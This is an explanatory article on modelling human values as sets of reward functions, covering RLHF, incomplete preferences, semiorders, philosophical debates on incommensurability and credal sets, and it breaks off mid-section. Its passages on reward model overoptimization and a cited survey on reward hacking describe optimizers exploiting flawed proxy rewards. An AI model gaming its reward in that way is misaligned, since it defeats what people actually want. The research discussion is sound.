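# Representing human values as sets of reward functions

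## One reward function or a set of them

A reward function gives each outcome, action or response a number, with a higher number meaning better. Engineers use reward functions to tell an AI system what to aim for. They nearly always give the system a single function, or have it learn one, and then train it to behave in ways that score highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit to rational choice theory, which models a person as maximising one utility function, and finds it in most methods by which AI systems learn what people want.

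The alternative is to represent someone's values with a reward set, which contains several reward functions, often infinitely many, none of which counts as the correct one. A single reward function assigns a number to each option, so it ranks every pair of options, either placing one higher or making them equal. In a reward set, some functions can place one option higher while others place it lower, which leaves the pair unranked. Decision theorists have proved that, under suitable conditions, such sets can represent preferences that don't rank every pair of options.

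### Policies, expected reward and optimizers

A reward function is usually part of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

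The same policy can collect different rewards on different occasions because of chance. Its expected reward is its average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes maximizing expected reward as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high expected reward. Some optimizers adjust the weights of a neural network over many rounds of training. A cruder one, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

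For a language model, the process often has only one step. The state is the user's prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible response.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write by hand a function that scores every answer to every question. Developers therefore train one on people's judgements, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a neural network, called the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score.

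The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r is the reward function and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

The formula predicts the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another from only the gap between their scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one gives 73 percent and a gap of three gives 95 percent. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training lowers the average loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

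The approximation rests on assumptions that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They assume that people's underlying preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c) and complete (for every pair, the person prefers one or the other), and that random noise explains why choices vary. Even then, they note, the data do not generally determine a unique reward function. For example, adding five points to every score leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. This particular ambiguity is harmless because it does not change any decision either.

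In the next stage an optimizer trains the language model against the reward model. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when two probability distributions match, and large when the trained model often gives responses that the starting model almost never gave.) The quantity to maximise is

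expected reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

where β sets the price of moving away. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ by one point of reward. With β = 1, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. A small difference in learned reward can thus decide almost everything when the penalty is weak, whether or not the difference reflects anything people care about.

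### Overoptimization

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Overoptimization begins when further increases in the learned reward lower the quality that the reward model was supposed to measure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with only three outputs. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and they also have a spurious feature with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If the learned reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent spurious feature, the outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst one ranks highest. The starting model rarely produces that output, so the reward looks sound on ordinary samples, where it ranks the two common outputs correctly. Strong optimisation moves probability onto the rare, worst output.

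Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimized against the proxies. As optimization continued, the proxy scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

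More data and larger reward models helped. The KL penalty did less: in these runs it worked like stopping the training early, and gave no better gold score for a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, could eliminate the decline for single reward models with a heavy enough penalty, at a significant cost in performance. (The ensembles of the title are groups of reward models trained separately for the same task.)

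How much optimisation is useful also depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain over the starting model grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed during optimisation. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. Under this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent.

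An imperfect reward model does not have to produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gets every score wrong but ranks the responses correctly, so picking the top response does no harm. Optimisation does harm when the proxy overrates the responses that optimisation selects, which often happens in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines even in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

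All the gold-model experiments use a single function as the true reward. To imitate real annotators, who agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels. This treats disagreement as error about one right answer, which may not be the best interpretation of what annotators do.

### A town with two rewards

To illustrate the other readings, suppose a town must decide how to use a plot of land and a fixed budget. It can build a clinic (A), lay out a park (B), make small improvements to both an existing clinic and an existing park (C), or postpone the decision (D). One reward function, r1, scores the options for health, and another, r2, scores them for recreation.

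| Option | r1 (health) | r2 (recreation) |
|---|---|---|
| A: clinic | 10 | 0 |
| B: park | 0 | 10 |
| C: small works at both | 4 | 4 |
| D: postpone | 3 | 3 |

The reward set contains every weighted average w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2, with w between 0 and 1. The clinic is the best option under r1, and the park is the best under r2. Both functions rank small works above postponing.

### Four things a reward set can stand for

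The table does not show why the town has a set of rewards instead of one. Perhaps the residents have an exact weighting of health against recreation, but the planner has seen too few of their votes to work it out. In that case, one reward in the set is right, but nobody yet knows which. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains however much data there is. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, explicitly adopts this interpretation. It assumes that there is a definite reward function behind the labels and that all the randomness comes from the act of choosing, so any uncertainty about the reward itself comes from limited data.

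The residents' values may instead be incomplete. The residents may know everything relevant about the clinic and the park and still rank neither above the other, without thinking them equally good. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Two such options are incomparable if they stay unranked when one of them improves slightly, such as when the park gains a few benches. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better option.

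Ordinary comparison data cannot record that a person finds two responses incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that annotators usually have to pick one. An annotator who cannot compare the responses may pick at random, and pick differently when shown the same pair again. Her choices then appear irrational if the learning system assumes complete preferences.

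A set can also allow for differences too small to matter. Small works beat postponement by only one point, and a council might reasonably not count that as a preference. The range of differences it ignores is called an indifference region. The town's set doesn't allow for this, because r1 and r2 both rank small works above postponement. It would need additional reward functions that shift the scores slightly and put postponement ahead.

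Finally, the town may contain people who disagree. Some residents hold r1 and others hold r2, each with a complete and settled ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such disagreement in two datasets that keep each annotator's separate judgement. Annotators diverged on about 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. More than three quarters of these cases involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, so most of the divergence did not look like error. For example, when the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, some annotators liked a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one.

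Reward models trained in the usual way mostly hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pooled scores from a five-point scale. Where annotators agreed, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. Where some annotators significantly preferred one response and some the other, the scores still differed by 1.34 points. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that pooling leaves a reward model unable to tell unanimous cases from evenly split ones.

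Training on the share of votes instead of the majority verdict keeps more information, but a single reward function can't represent disagreement separately from weak preference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A 70 to 30 split becomes a gap of 0.85, but a mild preference that everyone shares and reports with some noise can produce the same gap.

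What more data can do depends on these differences. If the planner is merely ignorant of the town's weighting, further votes will narrow the set, and enough well-chosen ones may shrink it to a single function. But suppose residents are forced to choose between a clinic and a park ten thousand times, and the answers divide evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers will estimate with high confidence that the two projects have equal reward. This is correct if the projects are equally good, but wrong if residents find them incomparable or if half the town wants a clinic and half wants a park. More answers would measure the split more precisely without removing it. Similarly, more data can measure a trivial difference more precisely but can't make it important.

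Other kinds of data can help to tell the cases apart. Annotators could be allowed to answer "neither", or asked to judge the same pair twice. Fang and colleagues want to learn both the average score of a response and how much opinions of it vary. They prove that both cannot be learned from comparisons alone, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore also ask whether each response meets a low and a high standard of quality. A person can also move from one case to another over time. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct many of their preferences while weighing reasons, so after a public meeting, a resident who could not rank the clinic and the park may form a ranking she did not have before.

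Whatever the set stands for, a system that acts on it faces three questions:

1. What does the optimizer do? With r1 favouring the clinic and r2 the park, it needs some rule for turning the set into a choice, and different rules can lead to different choices.
2. How cautious is it? Small works and postponement both avoid a score of zero, but they give up most of what the clinic or the park could achieve, and a system that always retreats to such options may be of little use.
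3. What can it truthfully report? It can tell the council without qualification that small works beat postponement. "The clinic is the best option" holds under r1 and fails under r2, so a report that leaves out the dependence on r1 would mislead the people who have to decide.

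## Incomplete preferences and indifference regions

The town can rank small works above postponement, but it cannot rank the clinic against the park. Such a ranking is a partial ordering. If x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y", a partial ordering is reflexive (x ≽ x for every option x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). It is complete if at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds for every pair of options.

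The relation x ≽ y means that option x is at least as good as option y. With a reward set, it holds when x scores at least as high as y under every reward function in the set. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x is better. If both hold, the options are equally good and the person is indifferent between them. If neither holds, the pair is unranked, which can happen only when the ordering is incomplete.

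### The small-improvement test

Philosophers tell incomparable options from equally good ones by improving one of them slightly, as with the extra park benches earlier. Suppose the architect adds a little garden to the clinic, which raises both of its scores by one point. The scores for health and recreation are now:

- A (clinic) = (10, 0)
- A+ (clinic with garden) = (11, 1)
- B (park) = (0, 10)

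A+ beats A under both rewards, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also beat B. But A+ does not beat B, because r2 gives A+ one point and B ten, and B does not beat A+, because r1 scores A+ higher. The clinic and the park are therefore incomparable.

The clinic outscores the park when the weight w on health is above 0.5, and adding a garden lowers that threshold to 0.45. The garden therefore changes the ranking only under reward functions with weights between those two values. To beat the park under every reward function in the set, the clinic would need ten points of recreation. More health alone would never be enough, since a clinic scoring (1000, 0) still loses to the park under r2.

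### From one utility function to a set

Decision theorists usually use utility functions instead of reward functions. They study preferences over lotteries, which are options with known probabilities for each outcome, such as a coin toss between the clinic and the park. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms, including completeness, ranks them by the expected value of a single utility function.

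Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt the theory without assuming completeness, which he considered "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He still used a single utility function, which always gives a higher number to the better of two ranked options. Unranked options can also get different numbers, so the function alone is not enough to identify which pairs are unranked. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as r1 and r2 do for the town, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one.

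A set of utility functions keeps the information that a single function loses. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set can represent incomplete preferences exactly. Their theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite set of outcomes meets. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the finite case, which they also credit to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. It has four axioms:

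- **Reflexivity** and **transitivity**, as defined above.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank. For example, p ≽ q holds exactly when "a 50 percent chance of p, otherwise r" is at least as good as "a 50 percent chance of q, otherwise r".
- **Continuity.** If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second.

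Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of lottery p under u. The preferences are complete exactly when a single function is enough.

The proof is geometric. Independence implies that the ranking of p and q depends only on the difference between their probabilities, p − q. The differences for which p is at least as good as q form a set. Adding two members of this set, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member, and continuity ensures that the set includes its boundary. The set is therefore a closed convex cone, and every such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to one utility function. A change from q to p is acceptable if p − q lies in all the half-spaces, which means that the change does not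 lower expected utility under any function in the set of utility functions.

Because the theorem applies to lotteries, it can imply rankings that are not obvious from a table of sure options. A coin toss between the clinic and the park has an expected score of 5 under every weighting, so it beats small works, which scores 4, even though neither project does so on its own.

Different sets can represent the same preferences. Two convex sets do so if they generate the same functions through multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, taking weighted averages and taking limits. The two functions r1 and r2 therefore give the same ordering as the infinitely many averages between them. Proportions within the set also have no fixed meaning. If the planner measured recreation in units a tenth of the size, r2 would become 10·r2 and the clinic would win only when w exceeded 10/11. The share of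 weights that favour the clinic would fall from a half to an eleventh, although the ordering would not change, so a report that "half the reward functions favour the clinic" would depend on the planner's choice of units.

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to arbitrary sets of outcomes when each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, showed that it does when the set of outcomes is finite or countably infinite, and that it can fail for larger sets. The theorem therefore covers a language model's possible responses, since they are finite strings of symbols and there are countably many such strings.

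The same mathematics applies when the residents each have a complete ranking but disagree. Suppose the town counts x as at least as good as y whenever every resident does. Danan and colleagues prove that each function in the town's set must then be a weighted sum of the residents' functions, with non-negative weights, plus a constant. This generalises a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who assumed that society also has a complete ranking and so obtained a single weighted sum. The town can leave some pairs unranked even though every resident ranks them all, and in the extreme case it ranks only the pairs on which they all agree. If some residents hold r1 and the others hold r2, the set of averages of r1 and r2, with w running from 0 to 1, represents this extreme case.

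### Thresholds and semiorders

A pair of options may be unranked because the difference between them is too small to notice or care about, rather than because values conflict. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) builds a theory of preference around such differences. Its best-known example, which *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes, is someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a row of 401 cups, starting at one cube and each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last, the drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the final one.

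In the simplest version of the theory, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + d,

where u is an ordinary utility function and d is a fixed threshold. Take three playgrounds with utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and let d = 1. The first and second differ by 0.8, so the person has no preference between them, and the same is true of the second and third. But the first and third differ by 1.6, so the person prefers the third. Indifference in this sense is not transitive, whereas equality is: if x is exactly as good as y, and y as z, then x is exactly as good as z.

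An ordering that comes from a fixed threshold is called a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for a finite set of options, three conditions on strict preference are enough to guarantee that a suitable u exists:

1. Nothing is preferred to itself.
2. If w is preferred to x, and y to z, then w is preferred to z or y is preferred to x.
3. If w is preferred to x, and x to y, then for any other option z, w is preferred to z or z is preferred to y.

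A threshold implies the last two conditions. In condition 2, whichever of w and y has the higher utility exceeds both x and z by more than d. In condition 3, w and y are more than 2d apart, so no z can be within d of both.

### A threshold as a band of utility functions

A threshold looks like an alternative to a reward set, since it uses only one utility function. In fact it is equivalent to a set. Take every function v that satisfies

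u(x) ≤ v(x) ≤ u(x) + d

for each option x, and let the value of each option vary within its range independently of the others. These functions form a band of height d above u.

If u(x) > u(y) + d, then every function in the band puts x above y, because the lowest value that any v can give x is u(x) and the highest it can give y is u(y) + d. If u(x) is not greater than u(y) + d, then some function in the band gives x its lowest value and y its highest, and so does not put x above y. The person therefore prefers x to y under the threshold rule exactly when x scores higher under every function in the band.

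The playgrounds have ranges of 0 to 1, 0.8 to 1.8 and 1.6 to 2.6, so only neighbouring ranges overlap. *The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015) equivalently lets each utility move up or down by at most half the threshold. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) also describes the more general interval order, in which the threshold, and therefore the width of the range, can differ between options.

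This works only if the values vary independently. If every function in the set were u plus a constant, the gaps between options would all stay the same, and the set would rank every pair exactly as u does.

A fixed threshold on expected utility violates the independence axiom for lotteries. With d = 1, the person prefers the third playground to the first by a gap of 1.6. If each is mixed with an equal chance of the second playground, the gap in expected utility shrinks to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the preference disappears, although independence requires it to survive. The band avoids this problem because the part the two lotteries share cancels out under each function. The uncertainty therefore halves along with the gap, and the third playground's lottery still has the higher expected utility under every function in the band. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation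 of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, study which axioms allow utility intervals to represent preferences over lotteries.

### Testing for a threshold or a conflict

A reward set can represent either a conflict of values or an indifference region, so the small-improvement test has to tell them apart. It fails to do so when the change is too small for the person to count as an improvement. For example, if the first two playgrounds are at 0 and 0.8, raising the first to 0.1 leaves the pair unranked, just as the garden did with the clinic and the park, but the person would not consider the first playground improved.

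Suppose instead that the improvement is large enough for the person to prefer the new version to the old one. Raising the first playground to 1.1 is enough for this, but the person still doesn't prefer it to the second, because the gap is only 0.3. Adding the same 1.1 to the second playground raises it to 1.9, and the person now prefers it to the original first playground. The test therefore has to improve each option in turn. If a threshold d explains the missing preference, the person must prefer at least one of the improved versions to the other original, because the option that started higher now exceeds both originals by more than d.

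In the town example, let B+ be the park with a small first-aid post, scoring (1, 11). The town prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but it does not prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. This breaks condition 2 of the semiorder, so no single threshold could produce the town's ordering. Thresholds that differ between options could not produce it either, because interval orders also satisfy condition 2.

| | Equally good | Within a threshold d | Incomparable |
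|---|---|---|---|
| Example | two identical parks | playgrounds at 0 and 0.8, d = 1 | clinic and park |
| Improve each option in turn, by an amount the person recognises | both improved versions win | at least one wins | both can fail to win |
| Gain that is sure to settle the matter | any gain | more than 2d in utility | enough to win under every reward function |

A council could have both incomparable options and a threshold. If it ignored differences of one point or less on either scale, its reward set would contain a band around r1 and another around r2. The council would no longer prefer small works to postponement or count the garden as an improvement to the clinic. An investigator who tested the council with the garden would therefore learn nothing about whether the clinic and the park are incomparable.

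### Whether human values are really incomplete

The theorems hold whether or not anyone's values are incomplete. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that many people's values are incomplete. He called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and he treated the small-improvement pattern as the sign of such pairs. He also thought that refusing to compare is part of holding some values. On his view, someone willing to trade a friend's company for money at a suitable price lacks the attitude that friendship requires.

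The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case, but she thinks the remaining pairs can still be compared. In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), she points out that people regularly choose between such options for good reasons, which she thinks would be impossible if the options could not be compared. She adds a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par when they are very different in kind, each is better in some relevant respect, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. One of her examples is a choice between two charities that would not be settled if one of them provided a hundred extra mosquito nets.

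A reward set does not distinguish parity from Raz's incommensurability, since in both cases neither option scores higher under every function. But what an AI system should do may depend on which view is right. Chang holds that a person facing a hard choice should commit to one of the options, and that the commitment can give that option new value. She proposes that AI systems be able to output "hard choice", in addition to choosing either option or flipping a coin.

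Chang's main example is a hiring system that finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative team player, and passes the choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the system gives productivity just enough extra weight to put the first candidate ahead, while keeping the rankings it has already delivered. If the committee picks the first candidate without committing to productivity, the system records the pick but still treats similar pairs as hard choices. Chang thinks predicting the commitment is no substitute for it, because the added value depends on the committee actually committing. The draft gives no test results, and Chang accepts that the need for human decisions could make such systems too slow for some uses. She considers this appropriate in fields full of hard choices, such as foster care and prison sentencing.

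Within AI research, Tan and colleagues argue for allowing preferences to be incomplete. If a system treats helpfulness, honesty and other values as separate inputs to one reward function, that function has to trade them off in every situation, including those where people cannot. Tan and colleagues cite two experimental papers as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates them. They suggest modelling decisions in three steps: evaluate the options by each value separately, combine the evaluations where possible, and decide using the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps. The formats they recommend include rewards with several components, like the town's pairs of scores, and utilities that are intervals, like the ranges in the band. They warn that a bare list of comparisons would take up a lot of space and offer little guidance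 in new situations. A reward set built from a few functions avoids both problems.

### Vagueness and ignorance

The philosopher John Broome explained the hard cases differently. In "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997), he argued that it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

In terms of the town, his argument starts from a long series of clinics, each slightly better than the one before. The worst is clearly worse than the park, the best is clearly better, and a zone of hard cases lies between them. Broome finds it implausible that this zone has a sharp edge, where one more chair in the waiting room makes the clinic better than the park. If the edge is blurred instead, there should be clinics near the top of the zone for which "the clinic is better" is neither true nor false, while "the park is better" is plainly false. But Broome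 holds that such an imbalance is enough to make the clinic better. A zone where both statements are plainly false therefore cannot have a blurred edge, so he concludes that the statements are indeterminate throughout the zone.

The argument depends heavily on the step from imbalance to "better". People who accept parity have a reason to reject that step. For them, the vague boundary lies between "better" and "on a par", and knowing that "the park is better" is false doesn't help to decide between those two.

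Chang also objects that people may settle a merely vague case, such as whether a minibus is a bus, by stipulation. They should not decide where to place a foster child by arbitrarily sharpening the phrase "the child's best interests". This example shows that some hard cases demand more than a stipulation, but it is less clear that vague cases never do. Whether a patient with almost no brain activity counts as dead may also be vague, and a hospital should not decide that arbitrarily.

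A reward set can also represent vagueness, if each function in it is one acceptable way of making "better" precise. On a common approach, a statement is true when it holds under every function in the set. The statement "either one project is better than the other or they are equally good" is then true, although it is indeterminate which of the three possibilities is the case. On Raz's or Chang's view, the statement is false. A system that tells the council "one of these is better, or they are equal, but there is no saying which" therefore adopts the vagueness view over Raz's and Chang's.

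The remaining possible explanation is that the residents have a complete ranking but do not know what it is. This also fits the small-improvement test, because people who are very unsure how the clinic compares with the park will still be unsure once the clinic has a garden. The experiments that Tan and colleagues cite face a similar difficulty, since a person who declines to rank two options may have no ranking or may not have worked it out.

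Chang replies with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. A person tasting jasmine and rooibos tea is the authority on which tastes better to her at that moment. She can judge that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving one would not make it taste better than the other. Chang admits that such cases tend to be trivial. The differences might also be too small for the tea drinker to notice, as they are for Luce's coffee drinker. To rule this out, she would have to improve each tea in turn by an amount she could taste. Chang also thinks that an all-knowing being could find it hard to rank two very different lives, one as a tax accountant and one as a lumberjack, but anyone who believes that a complete ranking exists will expect such a being to know it.

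None of these arguments rules out ignorance in every case, and different explanations may be right for different pairs. The exploitation argument, that a trader could lead a person with incomplete preferences through a series of losing swaps, is about whether such preferences are rational, not whether people have them. Whether the explanation is ignorance matters in practice for a system that has to act. The planner can sensibly ask how probable each weighting of health against recreation is if the town has an exact weighting that nobody knows, but not if the town's values are incomplete, because then there is no exact weighting to be uncertain about.

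## Credal sets, and why one distribution over rewards acts like a single reward

Suppose the town does have an exact ranking of its projects, given by either r1 or r2, but the planner does not know which. The standard approach is to give each reward function a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows how to derive such probabilities from an expert's behaviour. An agent with nothing more to learn about the reward behaves exactly as if it had only the average reward function, even though the distribution contains far more information.

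### Why the average is enough

The reason is that expected reward is linear in the reward function. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. (If the agent discounts later rewards, later visits count for less.) The policy's expected reward under r is then

J(r) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. If the agent gives r1 probability p and r2 probability 1 − p, its overall expectation is

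p·J(r1) + (1 − p)·J(r2) = Σ d(s, a) · [p·r1(s, a) + (1 − p)·r2(s, a)].

The right-hand side is the policy's expected reward under the average reward function, shown in square brackets. Every policy has the same value under the distribution as under this average, so the same policies are optimal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for any distribution over rewards by adapting a result from Ramachandran and Amir. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity in one of its proofs.

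With a probability of 1/2 on each reward function, the clinic (A) and the park (B) each have an expected reward of 5, small works (C) 4 and postponement (D) 3. The planner is now indifferent between the clinic and the park, and adding the little garden would make the planner prefer the clinic, because it raises the clinic's expected reward to 6. The distribution has thus turned an unranked pair into a tie. Small works never come first, whatever the probabilities. If p is the probability of the reward function that favors the clinic, the clinic's expected reward is 10p and the park's is 10(1 − p), so one of them is always at least 5. An optimizer with this kind of uncertainty still maximizes the average as hard as it would any other reward function.

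The average depends on the planner's choice of units, as does the share of weights that favour the clinic, so probabilities alone don't determine a decision. The planner also needs an exchange rate between a point of r1 and a point of r2.

The distribution matters when the agent can still learn. Suppose the planner can ask the town one free question that reveals the true reward function. The planner will then build the clinic if the answer is r1 and the park if it is r2, and get 10 either way, compared with an expected 5 for choosing now. In general, asking raises the expected reward by 10p or 10(1 − p), whichever is smaller, so it adds only one point if the planner is already 90 percent sure. An agent that kept only the average reward function would see no reason to ask. The derivation does not cover this case because the policy now responds to evidence about the reward, so d(s, a) depends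 on which reward function is true.

### Sets of probability distributions

A probability of exactly 1/2 may be more precise than the planner's evidence warrants. The classic example of people who seem to lack precise probabilities is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". If they had a single probability distribution, the first choice would mean that they considered red more probable than blue, and the second would mean the opposite.

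One response is to represent beliefs by a set of distributions. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the name credal set for a set that is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. For a credal set K and a quantity f, such as the payoff of a bet,

- the lower expectation is the smallest value of E_p[f] for any p in K, and
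- the upper expectation is the largest.

In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 is 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 2/3 on "not red" and 1/3 on "not blue". Someone who ranks bets by their lower expectations will therefore choose red over blue and "not red" over "not blue", a pair of choices that no single distribution can explain.

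Because expectation is linear, a computer can find a bet's lowest and highest expected values over a credal set by checking only the set's corners. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives an example with three outcomes and three corners: (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A bet that pays 1, 0 and −1 on the three outcomes has expected values of 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at these corners. Its lower expectation is therefore −1/2 and its upper expectation is 1/6.

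### From a credal set to a reward set

The averaging argument applies to each distribution in a credal set over rewards, so each one gives an average reward function. Because averaging is linear, these averages form a convex set. The agent can replace the credal set with this set of average rewards without changing the lower or upper expectation of any option. For example, if the probability of r1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the result is the town's reward set with the weight w limited to that range. As before, the replacement is safe only when the agent has nothing more to learn.

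The planner's decision rule determines how it uses the set. Maximin, one of several such rules, picks the option with the highest lower expectation. The table shows how the lower expectations change as the planner's probability for r1 becomes less precise.

| Probability of r1 | A: clinic | B: park | C: small works | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | A or B |
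| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | A, B or C |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |

The planner switches to small works when the interval reaches both down to 0.4 and up to 0.6. With an interval from 0.3 to 0.55, the park is worth at least 4.5, so the planner still builds the park. Maximin can therefore choose small works even when every distribution in the credal set favours either the clinic or the park.

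The table leaves out the option of tossing a coin between the clinic and the park, which would do better than small works in every row. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, explains that this general kind of hedging appeals to a maximin agent because it reduces the agent's exposure to the unknown probability. But a council may be unwilling to decide a building project by tossing a coin.

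Hill also reports a common complaint that maximin is too cautious. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn, and its credal set allows every mix. It will prefer to bet on black from a second urn that it knows has only one black ball in a hundred. One reply is that the set need not include everything the evidence leaves open. Narrowing the set avoids the problem but makes it unclear what the set represents. For agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when its set contains the other's. A planner who uses the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 may therefore have weaker evidence than one who uses 0.45 to 0.55, or the same evidence and less tolerance for uncertainty, and we cannot tell which from their choices.

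### When beliefs and values are both uncertain

So far the planner has known what each project would achieve. Suppose the council now considers a plan to build the clinic if the town's population ages and the park if it doesn't. One resident holds r1 and thinks ageing is 90 percent likely, while another holds r2 and thinks it is 10 percent likely. Each values the plan at 9, because each expects to get the project they want, so both prefer it to a health and sports centre that scores 8 under either reward function.

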